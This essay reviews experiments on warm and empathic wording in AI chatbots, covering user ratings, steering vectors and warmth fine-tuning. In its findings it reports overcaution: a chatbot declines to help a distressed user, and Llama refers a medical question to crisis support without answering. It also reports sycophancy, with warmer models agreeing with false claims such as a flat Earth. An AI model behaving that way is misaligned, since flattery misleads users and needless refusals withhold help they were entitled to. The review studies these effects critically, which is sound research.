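The exercise-coaching experiment in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* came closer to keeping the content the same. All three versions of the chatbot used GPT-4o, asked about the same things and offered the same exercises for relieving stress. The non-empathetic version had instructions not to express empathy, and the standard version relied on the model's own way of expressing it. In follow-up sessions, the empathetic version first looked for cues in each message, such as self-criticism, then drew on the strategies health professionals use to respond to those cues in patients.

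Many of these strategies went beyond sympathy. If a user implied that they had done badly ("I could have done better"), the most heavily weighted strategy was a question about the coaching, such as whether they would like to review their goals together. The empathetic version's warmth therefore depended on what the user said, and it could add engagement rather than take the place of help.

The pilot's 21 participants enjoyed the non-empathetic version more but found the empathetic one easier to use. They had only two sessions, a few minutes apart, and in the second they pretended that two days had passed and they had missed their exercise goals. Only eight people used the non-empathetic version and nine the empathetic one, and the researchers don't treat the result as conclusive.

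For the main trial, 33 people agreed to use the chatbot every two days for six weeks, changing version each week. The researchers could analyse the data of only 13. The averages again slightly favoured the non-empathetic version on most measures, but none of the differences between these averages was statistically significant:

| Average rating | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
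| The recommendation is useful | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| I intend to follow it | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| I enjoyed chatting | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.70 |
| The chatbot helped me relieve stress | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.22 |
| The chatbot was sincere | 4.55 | 4.93 | 5.04 |

People's intention to follow the advice rose faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one, by about 0.08 points a week on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.031), and so did their confidence that they could follow it (*p* = 0.047). Half of the people who dropped out had last used the non-empathetic version, compared with 17 percent who had last used the empathetic one. With this many tests on so few people, some of these results may well be due to chance, but the trial gives little reason to believe that the pilot had found a real drawback.

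Many participants never noticed that the chatbot's empathy varied, and some rated the non-empathetic version highest for empathy. Several said in interviews that they had wanted help with exercise and hadn't been thinking about empathy. The 106 people who filled in the recruitment survey tended to prefer a direct coach to an empathetic one, but they wanted personalized advice. Among those who noticed the difference, one said that the empathetic version showed it "was actually listening". Another usually enjoyed it but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was very stressed, which suggests that even well-fitted empathy can take more attention than someone can spare.

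### Caring phrases around a failed answer

Warmth cannot take the place of help if researchers write the answers in advance and only add warm phrases to them. Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, using a chatbot that matched each question to one of a fixed set of answers. In 2021, 196 unvaccinated adults in Belgium asked it their own questions for about three to five minutes. For roughly half of them, many answers included an extra phrase such as "Good question!", "I understand your concern" or a reminder that the choice was theirs. The others got the same answers without these phrases.

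Participants then rated ten statements on a five-point scale. The researchers call this measure perceived user autonomy, but it includes "I felt understood during the conversation" and a statement about whether the chatbot cared about the participant as a person. It is therefore closer to perceived responsiveness than the outcomes in the student and coaching experiments, although it also covers whether the chatbot answered fully and left people free to choose.

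On average, the phrases made little difference (2.94 with them and 3.05 without, *p* = 0.34). Their effect depended on how often the chatbot replied that it didn't understand the question. If *f* is the share of such replies in a conversation, the researchers' estimates imply that

effect of the phrases = 0.03 − 3.36*f*

The phrases had almost no effect when the chatbot always gave an answer, but they lowered the score by about 0.39 points when it failed to understand one question in eight. The harm becomes statistically significant once failures exceed about 8 percent of replies. The paper gives this threshold as 4 percent, but the figure in its table is measured from the sample's average, which was itself 4 percent. Participants asked eight or nine questions on average, so a single failure was enough to pass the threshold.

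Trzebiński and colleagues suggest that a caring manner leads people to expect more, which makes a failure more jarring. Branch and Covaci build on this result to argue that the risk of a warm style depends on the gap between the role it implies and what the system can do. If this is right, a warm reply that leaves out the answer could both raise the user's expectations and disappoint them.

However, a lack of help can't be the full explanation. About one time in eight, the chatbot answered a different question from the one asked, and these answers did not make the phrases harmful, even though they were no more useful than an admission of failure. Perhaps people particularly disliked being told "I understand your concern" by a chatbot that soon afterwards said it didn't understand.

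The researchers assigned the phrases at random but not the failures, so people whose questions confused the chatbot may have differed from the rest. Since 78 percent of participants saw no failure, the pattern depends on 44 people. The researchers also tested four measures of the chatbot's performance and found an effect for only one, though that result (*p* = 0.007) would remain significant after a correction for four tests. Today's assistants are more likely to give a vague answer such as "cut whatever feels less important", and this experiment can't show whether people would react to that the same way.

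### Expressing feelings or offering help

If caring phrases can sound hollow, an assistant might do better to say that it wants to help. *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) compared the two approaches in a scripted conversation about chest pain. Participants imagined having the symptoms, answered the chatbot's questions and were all told that the cause was most likely muscular tension. The chatbots differed only in the phrases added to the script, and each warm chatbot used three or four. One expressed understanding ("I can well understand your concerns"), another expressed sympathy ("I am sorry to hear that"), and a third offered help ("I will give my best to help you"). A fourth chatbot used no such phrases.

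Seitz ran the experiment with 355 people and then again with 345, this time giving the chatbot a man's name and a photograph of a doctor. Participants rated its warmth and its authenticity, meaning how far it seemed to be itself and not to be faking its behaviour to please them:

| Added phrases | Warmth, no name | Authenticity, no name | Warmth, named | Authenticity, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
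| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 |
| Understanding | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 |
| Sympathy | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 |
| Offers of help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 |

All the phrases made the chatbot seem warmer, but those expressing understanding or sympathy also made it seem clearly less authentic. Offers of help reduced perceived authenticity less in the first experiment and had no reliable effect on it in the second, so they seem to be the safer way to sound warm.

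None of this detectably changed people's trust in the chatbot or their intention to use it. Seitz's estimates suggest that two effects cancelled out. In the first experiment, expressions of understanding raised intention to use by 0.21 points because they made the chatbot seem warmer, and lowered it by 0.25 points because they made it seem less authentic. This breakdown assumes that warmth and authenticity cause trust. The experiment could not test that assumption because it varied only the phrases.

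In another experiment, 361 people watched a recorded text conversation in which a human doctor used the same phrases. The phrases made the doctor seem warmer and no less authentic. The comparison isn't exact because these participants only watched the conversation, but it suggests that people object more to a machine using the phrases than to the phrases themselves.

Like "I am sorry to hear that", the offer "I will give my best to help you" was only words, and the chatbot that used it was no more useful than the others. Seitz suggests that chatbots should stress that they are there to help instead of expressing feelings. That is reasonable as advice about tone, but the experiment doesn't show that people prefer practical help to sympathy, because nobody got any extra help.

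### What users wanted from an empathic reply

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with one of four chatbots about their own work and personal problems over about four weeks. They rated every reply on seven aspects of empathy. They considered empathy relevant to only 46 percent of the replies, so an assistant with a standing instruction to be empathic would probably often offer empathy where users saw no need for it.

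When participants ranked the seven aspects, they most often put understanding of their perspective and goals first (54 times). An appropriate response came first 37 times and recognition of their feelings 36 times, so participants didn't clearly value one of these above the other. One wrote that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Others said that the order depended on the conversation, and that recognizing feelings mattered more when the problem was personal.

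One participant's complaint describes a response that offered sympathy but almost no help. The participant had told the chatbot about feeling guilty and heartbroken over suing a sister. The chatbot said it was really sorry to hear that but couldn't help, and recommended talking to a professional or someone trusted. The participant understood the recommendation but felt that the chatbot had turned down a cry for help.

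Advice can also take the place of understanding. A participant who was worried about several projects got seven suggestions and called them overwhelming. The chatbot apologized and gave three more, and the participant found its empathy superficial. Another, who had described problems with a boss, gave a reply the lowest rating because it went straight to solutions. Unlike the user with the Friday deadline, these participants wanted something else before solutions, and a question would have been an easy way to find that out. One participant was pleasantly surprised when the chatbot asked for the list it was supposed to summarize.

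A single poor reply was associated with a rating 0.66 points lower for the whole conversation, on a five-point scale and after adjusting for other factors. Longer replies were not rated as more empathic, so a model can't make up for a missing answer just by writing more.

Suh and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for instructing an assistant to be empathic. GPT-4 scored 0.35 points higher for overall empathy with such an instruction than without it (*p* = 0.015). But the instruction drew on all seven aspects, including curiosity about the user, attention to their circumstances and knowing when to give advice, so it required engagement as well as warmth. Telari and colleagues' warm chatbot may have done well for a similar reason.

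### Which results isolate warmth

Only Seitz and Trzebiński et al. kept the content fixed, so only they estimated *a*, the effect of warm wording by itself. Neither found that it did overall harm, which fits the idea that users rate a warm assistant lower because of what it leaves out. But both experiments used short, scripted answers, and Seitz measured trust, not responsiveness. Seitz's results on authenticity also suggest that warm wording can have a negative effect of its own, even if something else offsets it.

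The coaching trial came close to testing warmth alone, but its empathetic version could ask extra questions and prolong the conversation, and the trial was too small to detect a modest effect in either direction. Nixon and colleagues deliberately removed content, whereas the instruction in the GPT-4 comparison probably added engagement along with warmth. The supportive teammate's low ratings and GPT-4's higher ones therefore shouldn't be attributed to warmth.

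None of these experiments estimated *d*, the amount of content that an ordinary warmth instruction removes. Seitz fixed it at zero, as did Trzebiński and colleagues, and Nixon and colleagues set it by rule. Fine-tuning a model to be warm can make it less accurate, but a reply can be accurate and still leave out the deadline. Measuring *d* wouldn't require participants. Researchers could give the same model several hundred ordinary requests with and without a warmth instruction, and count the usable suggestions, questions and disagreements in each set of replies. If the counts were the same, displacement could not explain why users rated the warm version lower.

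## How much warmth, and for how long

An assistant's reply can include everything useful and still be warmer than the user wants. Warmth that is charming at first can also become tiresome within days if every reply sounds the same. Researchers can't tell whether this happens from a single short chat, or learn how much warmth is too much by comparing one warm assistant with one plain one.

Kirk and colleagues varied both the amount of warmth and how long participants were exposed to it. They gave each participant a model at one of five levels, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. More than half of the participants talked to the same model every weekday for four weeks.

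### Setting the dose

The five models had to differ in how sociable they were and, as far as possible, in nothing else. The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model whose activations they could change. The direction they added, called a steering vector, acts at one layer of the model, layer 31. To find it, Kirk and colleagues generated thousands of conversations in which the same message had both a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. For an activation *h*, a vector *v* and a reply *r*, let

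gain(*r*) = log P(*r* | *h* + *dv*) − log P(*r* | *h*)

This is how much likelier the reply becomes after adding the vector (*d* = +1) or subtracting it (*d* = −1). Training looks for the *v* with the highest average value of

log σ(*dβ* [gain(seeking reply) − gain(avoiding reply)])

Here σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the steered model departs from the original. When *d* is +1, the value is high if the vector favours the seeking reply over the avoiding one, and when *d* is −1, the reverse is true. The result is one vector that can push the model in either direction, and the researchers can add half of it for a half dose.

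A prompt has to describe each level of warmth in words, and the model has to interpret a phrase like "moderately friendly". Kirk and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another model scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Each full step in intensity raised the score by 0.78 points for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude, compared with 2.39 for the steered Llama. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves, since the researchers steered only Llama.

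Users can also undo a prompt more easily than steering. When simulated users asked the assistant halfway through to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, the prompted models' scores moved by about four points, while the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 at doses of ±1.5.

Steering doesn't always work this well. Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that its effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. Before the main trials, Kirk and colleagues checked their vector on 297 people, who saw relationship-seeking rise steadily with the dose and no significant loss of coherence. Within the range of doses used in the trials, the steered model scored within 2 to 5 percent of the unsteered model on most standard tests of ability.

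Sycophancy, however, rose from 36.9 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 percent at +1.5, so people on the higher doses had a model that was both friendlier and more likely to agree with them. Any reaction to the strongest dose could therefore be due to the agreement.

### Where the curve peaks

The four-week trial began with 2,028 British adults, about 400 at each level. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes a day, half of them about personal matters such as health and relationships and half about government policy. Half used a model that remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated the model from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Another 1,506 people took part in a separate single-session trial.

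Over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more likeable and 5.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones.

Appeal and attachment peaked at +0.5 and fell at +1, so it would be easy to conclude that the strongest dose did worse than the default, but these results don't establish that. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the ratings:

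score(λ) = *k*₀ + *k*₁λ + *k*₂λ² + *k*₃λ³

The headline figures compare the average of the two positive doses with the average of the two negative ones. Ignoring the other factors in the trial, that difference works out as

1.5*k*₁ + 1.125*k*₃

The default score, *k*₀, has dropped out, and so has *k*₂, which does much of the work of bending the curve downwards. Two curves can therefore give the same headline figure and disagree about the strongest dose. In these invented examples, *k*₁ is 6 and *k*₃ is −2 in both, while *k*₂ is −3 in the first and −5 in the second:

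| Dose (λ) | First curve, compared with default | Second curve, compared with default |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −7 | −9 |
| −0.5 | −3.5 | −4 |
| 0 (default) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 |

Both curves give a headline difference of 6.75 points and peak at +0.5. Both also have the signs that Kirk and colleagues found for likeability and engagingness, with *k*₁ positive and the other two negative. But an assistant with too much warmth still scores higher than the default on the first curve, while on the second it scores lower. Only the second curve would support the claim that added warmth can backfire.

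Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at the top of the scale to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that people are put off when a machine shows excessive emotion or claims to have lived through things. If so, the problem is partly pretence, and an equally kind assistant that didn't claim a past might avoid it.

People's behaviour followed a less clear pattern than their ratings. At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once for the same pay. Forty-four percent said goodbye. They did so most often with moderately relationship-seeking models, but also fairly often with the coldest one, so the seeking and avoiding models did not differ reliably overall. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8 percent felt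 more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other models.

### Four weeks of the same manner

After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, in which the pleasure of something fades as people get used to it.

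The gap in ratings narrowed slightly more because people grew to like the colder models than because they tired of the warmer ones. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17. Perhaps people got used to a curt manner, or came to value a model that kept to the point.

The warmer models were still ahead after a month. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but people's opinions may equally have settled by then. The trial supports the view that warmth loses some of its appeal with use, but no warm model in it became less engaging than a cold one.

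People who talked about personal matters at first found the AI 2.7 points more engaging than people who debated policy did, but this lead, like the effect of warmth, faded, shrinking by 0.22 points per session. Some of what looks like boredom with a warm manner may just be novelty wearing off.

People rated the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models about equally helpful throughout the month. Students in the five-week classroom study also held a steady opinion of the supportive teammate, which they found not very helpful from the start. Opinions about usefulness may settle sooner than opinions about charm, so developers who train models on first impressions could overrate warmth. Gausen raises this risk about training on short-term preferences in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*.

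### Feeling understood, then less so

The results for perceived understanding are the most important here because they come closest to perceived responsiveness. Every Friday, participants rated how connected they had felt to the AI, how aware it seemed of what they were thinking or feeling, and how well it really understood them. The relationship-seeking models led by 10.3 points on the average of these three ratings, a larger lead than they had on likeability.

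This limits the claim that warmth makes an assistant seem less responsive. Two of the three statements are directly about understanding, and none mentions care, where kind wording alone can raise ratings. The lead is also an average over four weeks, so a good first impression can't explain it, but the comparison is only with deliberately cold models.

But perceived understanding declined over the month, even as people became more attached to the relationship-seeking models. This supports a weaker version of the claim, in which a warm manner makes people feel understood at first, but less so over time. The decline would fit with users gradually learning that the caring phrases would appear whatever they wrote. Over twenty conversations, they may also have discovered how much the model missed, which could happen with a plain assistant too.

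The trial's memory test suggests how warmth might produce the first impression. Relationship-seeking models seemed better at remembering earlier conversations even when they had no memory, by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A friendly manner evidently made people think the model was keeping track of them. The user with the Friday deadline might likewise assume that an assistant that sounds concerned has noted her daughter's recital.

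Real memory did not make the models more likeable, engaging or helpful, although participants easily noticed it, rating the models with memory at 83.6 for remembering and the others at 33.0. This is a problem for the idea that warmth needs to be combined with personal details. The best defence of that idea is that remembering last week's conversation is different from responding well to today's message, which a model can do without any memory. Still, the result suggests that mentioning more facts about a user is not enough to improve her opinion of the model.

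Wanting to continue is also not a good sign that people feel understood. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, and more steeply with the more relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Individually, 23 percent of participants came to like their AI less while growing sadder to part from it. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. A company that judged its assistant's warmth by how often people came back could mistake this pattern for satisfaction.

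A month with a warmer model also made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Their mood after each conversation was slightly better than with a colder model, but the benefit shrank as the sessions went on.

### Three levels set by a prompt

Most developers add warmth with words, as Kadambi and colleagues did when they prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth. The prompt also set one of three levels of competence, for nine combinations in all. Fifty-eight people, mostly students, chatted with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Each participant had two exchanges with every combination and then rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

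The table gives the change in the average rating at each step up in warmth:

| Rating | Minimal to medium | Medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| How warm it was | +1.75 | +1.08 |
| Whether it shared the user's feelings | +1.11 | +0.57 |
| Whether it could take the user's perspective or understand their intent | +1.08 | +0.26 |
| How human-like it was | +1.02 | +0.29 |
| Trust | +0.54 | +0.06 |

Every change in the first column is statistically significant, but only the top two in the second column are. At the maximal level, people noticed the extra warmth and thought the chatbot shared their feelings more. They did not reliably think it understood them better, since a friendlier tone is only indirect evidence of understanding.

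The levelling-off is less certain than it looks. The rise of 0.26 in perspective-taking has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to half a point. The researchers can be fairly confident that the second step had a smaller effect than the first, but they can't rule out that it had some effect.

Competence raised perceived understanding about as much as warmth did. Moving from minimal to medium competence raised the chatbot's rating for perspective-taking by 1.05 points and its rating for warmth by 1.1 points. A developer whose assistant seems cold might therefore check the quality of its answers. Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human-like. That would mean warmth can backfire, but the interaction between warmth and competence was not statistically significant for human-likeness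 (*p* = 0.154).

In a separate part of the experiment, 57 other people talked to a chatbot that the researchers had prompted to show different levels of two kinds of empathy. Raising its cognitive empathy (grasping another person's point of view) from minimal to medium made people rate it 0.75 points more useful. Raising its affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings) had no detectable effect on usefulness. Telling a chatbot to work out what the user means seems to make it more useful than telling it to share the user's feelings.

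### Plateaus and reversals

Kadambi and colleagues found something like a plateau in perceived understanding, whereas Kirk and colleagues found a reversal in appeal and attachment between the moderate and strongest doses. Adding warmth past a plateau neither raises nor lowers users' ratings, though the extra phrases still take up space and may come with more agreement. Past the point of reversal, more warmth lowers ratings, and if they fall below the default's, the instruction has made the product worse.

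The two experiments may not conflict. A prompt for "maximal" warmth may produce less warmth than a full steering vector, so the chatbot may never have reached the point where people begin to react badly. The results with GPT-4o make this plausible, since describing higher levels in words moved its behaviour only a third as far as steering moved Llama's. Participants also saw each level for two exchanges, between colder or warmer levels, which made differences easy to notice but gave them no time to tire of any level.

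The steering results also may not carry over to a warm prompt. The vector adds the same push whatever the user writes, whereas a prompted model can be less warm with someone who writes curtly, or stop being chummy when asked. This flexibility was a weakness in the researchers' tests because users could receive less warmth than intended. In a product, it would be considerate, and it could delay or prevent the habituation seen in the trial.

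The steering results may understate the risk in one respect, because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median 2025 model already behaves like Llama with a dose of about 0.3. If other models are also most appealing near 0.5, a little added warmth would bring such a model to that peak, and an instruction as strong as the step from 0 to +0.5 would push it past the peak.

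## Designing a persona that is warm and responsive

Developers could make an assistant's warmth depend on what the user has said, ask for behaviour that shows understanding instead of naming a quality such as warmth, aim for a moderate level of warmth, and let users adjust it. Some evidence supports each of these changes, but no published experiment appears to have tested them together.

### Rewriting the instruction

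Suppose a system prompt contains the line "Be warm and caring." A model can comply by opening every reply with "I'm really glad you reached out." The version below is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it:

> Answer the user's question first, unless their message is mainly about something painful. In that case, respond to that before giving advice. Use details from their message where they change your answer. If you can't tell whether they want comfort or practical help, ask one short question. When they share good or bad news, respond to it specifically in a sentence or two. Otherwise, an ordinary friendly tone is enough. If they are wrong about a fact, correct them kindly and plainly. If they ask for a different tone, keep to it.

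With this prompt, the user with the Friday deadline should get a reply similar to the fitted warm reply. A user whose father has just died should get condolences before advice about the will, and a user who wants a spreadsheet formula should get the formula.

The assistant should answer first to prevent displacement, except when people want understanding before solutions, as some *SENSE-7* participants did. The user's details should change the answer, because Kirk and colleagues' memory test suggests that mentioning more facts about a user is not enough. The assistant should probably ask one question rather than several, which could overwhelm somebody who is very stressed.

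The prompt relies on the model to recognize when somebody wants comfort, and the model will sometimes get this wrong. The model could also turn "a sentence or two" into a new template. A developer could check for this by running the swap test on the warm sentences alone and counting the usable suggestions in replies written under each prompt.

### What warmth can cost in accuracy

The line about correcting mistakes is there because making a model warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues put the same questions to five models and to versions they had fine-tuned to be warmer. The warmer versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

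The average rise of 7.43 percentage points in the error rate is easy to confuse with two other figures in the paper. Relative to the original models' error rates, errors rose by 60.3 percent on average. (A model that went from 10 wrong answers in 100 to 16 would show a rise of 6 percentage points, or 60 percent.) The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is above the average for any of the four tests, so it presumably describes particular models and kinds of message.

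The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user admired or deferred to the model, it shrank to 5.24. Anger, happiness and closeness made no reliable difference. The gap was also wider, at 11 points, when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

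This is a problem for conditional warmth, because an assistant that was warm only to sad users would be warm where warmth reduced accuracy most. A rule about when to be warm therefore needs to come with a rule about correcting mistakes. However, these models had learned to be warm all the time, so the experiment can't show whether a conditionally warm model would make the same errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors to 6.99 points. The shorter replies also included more caring phrases, so they probably left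 out some content, although the researchers didn't measure this.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, which suggests that training on these conversations was not harmful in itself. But the cold replies were also more concise and direct than the warm ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of friendliness.

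The researchers also gave three unmodified models a warm system prompt. When users stated mistaken beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. People confirmed that the fine-tuned models' replies came across as warmer, but the researchers didn't measure perceived responsiveness, so the study can't show whether a warm but wrong answer makes an assistant seem less responsive.

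### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training itself may cause much of the decline. Fine-tuning a model on casual conversations may make it worse at exam-style questions, whatever the tone of those conversations. To test this, they trained three small models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the public collection that Ibrahim and colleagues had used.

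They prepared the conversations in three versions. One kept the original replies, and one rewrote them using Ibrahim and colleagues' warm instructions. The third adapted the tone to the topic: direct for facts and code, firm with users who were mistaken, professional for medicine and other high-stakes subjects, and warm for emotional ones. These are the average scores across the three models:

| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone adapted to topic |
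|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

On the first three tests, training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. This comparison is cleaner than the one with cold replies because the researchers left the control replies unchanged. If the result holds generally, a developer who fine-tunes a model for warmth and finds it less accurate shouldn't assume that the friendly wording caused the drop.

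But this is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which should also have got worse if the conversations were the problem. The difference may come from model size and the amount of training data. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on larger models, and only their smallest model lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations. So Shi and colleagues' result is good evidence that fine-tuning can harm small models regardless of tone, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless in large ones.

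Their second training set was smaller and closer to the tests, with 4,803 examples from ten sources, including mathematics problems, medical questions and requests for emotional support. Warm training on these examples hardly changed the average scores for trivia, misconceptions or medical questions, which the researchers take as further evidence that mismatched data had caused the earlier losses. However, the counselling score hardly changed either, going from 3.66 to 3.60. On a separate set of questions, automatic raters usually found the warm models more empathetic. Still, some of the accuracy may have survived because this training made the models only slightly warmer.

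The honesty results are less favourable to warmth. In this test, a user presses the model to support a falsehood, for example by asking for an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax, and the researchers check whether the model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Training on the smaller set with a warm tone lowered the average score from 50 to 35 percent, while adapting the tone to the topic gave 52 percent. Both versions used the same user messages, so the difference must come from the replies. There was no version in a neutral tone, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall warmth caused, but developers clearly need to consider tone as well as data.

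### Graded and conditional prompts

Most developers who want a warmer assistant will start with a prompt, so the most useful part of Shi and colleagues' paper for these developers is the prompting experiment. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, using 11 datasets with 6,716 examples in total. Four of the prompts formed a scale. The minimal one forbade emotional language, the light one allowed an occasional "Happy to help", the moderate one asked for concern in every response, and the extreme one made emotional connection the highest priority. A fifth prompt, "global warmth", used Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions.

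The other three made warmth conditional. "Selective empathy" asked the model to acknowledge feelings briefly on emotional topics and to be concise on factual ones. "Accuracy first" put correctness above tone, and "guardrailed warmth" combined conditional warmth with rules against agreeing with false claims. The table shows some of the results:

| Prompt | Maths, GPT-4o-mini | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | Counselling empathy, GPT-4o-mini | Medical exam, Llama | Counselling empathy, Llama |
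|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 91.5% | 73.2% | 3.67 | 55.0% | 3.47 |
| Light | 89.6% | 74.0% | 3.91 | 56.0% | 3.75 |
| Moderate | 87.8% | 74.0% | 4.18 | 53.0% | 4.04 |
| Extreme | 86.1% | 72.0% | 4.73 | 51.6% | 4.69 |
| Global warmth | 84.6% | 62.0% | 4.34 | 42.6% | 4.67 |
| Selective empathy | 90.4% | 74.6% | 3.35 | 61.8% | 3.64 |
| Accuracy first | 88.6% | 73.0% | 3.79 | 58.6% | 3.78 |
| Guardrailed warmth | 90.1% | 73.6% | 3.79 | 61.4% | 3.77 |

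The light and moderate prompts raised the empathy scores with little loss of knowledge, though GPT-4o-mini's maths got slightly worse with each step. These results are a reason to start with moderate warmth, as is Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which appeal peaked at a moderate dose. Global warmth was the worst of the eight on trivia for GPT-4o-mini and on the medical exam for Llama. The damage on trivia may be smaller than it appears, because exact-match scoring could mark a correct but paraphrased answer wrong.

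Warm prompts improved some results. Global warmth raised Llama's maths score from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because the long prompt helped a weak model organize its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini gave safe responses to 88 percent of risky requests under the extreme prompt, compared with 77 percent under the minimal one. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt will have the same effect on another model, or even on another task.

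The conditional prompts kept most of the accuracy but little of the empathy. With the selective empathy prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored lower on counselling than with the prompt that forbade emotional language. Shi and colleagues blame the line "Do not add unnecessary warmth", which the model seems to have applied even to people asking for emotional support. Their explanation is plausible, because the guardrailed warmth prompt also limited validation to one or two sentences but scored higher. The illustrative prompt above therefore describes when to offer comfort and allows a friendly tone elsewhere, instead of forbidding unnecessary warmth.

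GPT-4o scored the counselling replies under instructions to reward those that are "warm, validating, and responsive to the emotional need", which gives long, affectionate replies an advantage. The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, but they can't show how users would feel. There were only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health. A brief acknowledgement could score 3.4 with this judge and still suit somebody who mentioned being stressed while asking about a tax form.

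None of the prompts made much difference to how often the models agreed with users. On questions about philosophy, politics and language research, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion at least 89 percent of the time, and Llama did so at least 77 percent of the time. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so matching the user isn't always a mistake. But if a developer's main worry is flattery, lowering the warmth in the prompt is unlikely to be enough.

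Shi and colleagues also tested adding an emotional sentence to factual questions. The unmodified Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning problems fell from 43 to 29 percent, and the model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A frightened person who asks a medical question usually still wants the answer, so even a model without a warmth instruction may need to be instructed to give it.

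### How much users and tasks differ

A prompt that suits most people may suit others badly. Derner and colleagues looked for such differences in their experiment with the friendly and direct map guides. Of the 312 people who used a chatbot, 76 percent found the embassy with the friendly guide and 62 percent with the direct one. Satisfaction with the communication was about 6 points higher for the friendly guide, on a scale from 19 to 133, but participants did not find it reliably more helpful or natural.

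The full analysis doesn't establish the claim, made in one version of the paper's abstract, that friendliness improved task completion among women only. Women's odds of success were 2.9 times as high with the friendly guide as with the direct one, a statistically significant difference. Men's were about 1.4 times as high, which was not significant. But a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. That requires comparing the two effects directly, and the difference between them was not significant (*p* = 0.14). Derner and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for future studies and advise against choosing an assistant's style according to a user's gender.

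The two guides differed in how much help they were told to give, as well as in tone. Both had the same route, but the researchers told the friendly guide to repeat directions patiently if the user got confused and to offer local tips, and told the direct one to be "curt" and not to suggest clarifications. The friendly guide may have done better because it explained more. If so, the result supports asking for helpful behaviour as much as asking for warmth.

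The written directions worked best, but they included details that both chatbots gave only when the user asked, such as which of several churches was the right one. This part of the experiment therefore provides little evidence about chatbots in general, but it suggests that an assistant should offer the information a user is likely to need.

People who often used chatbots were more satisfied with the guide but less likely to find the embassy. The researchers suggest that frequent users may rely too heavily on a chatbot's guidance and check it less. Participants never learned whether they had chosen the right building, so their satisfaction could not reflect whether the guide had led them there. Users of real assistants often don't learn whether the guidance was right either, which is a reason not to judge a persona by satisfaction alone.

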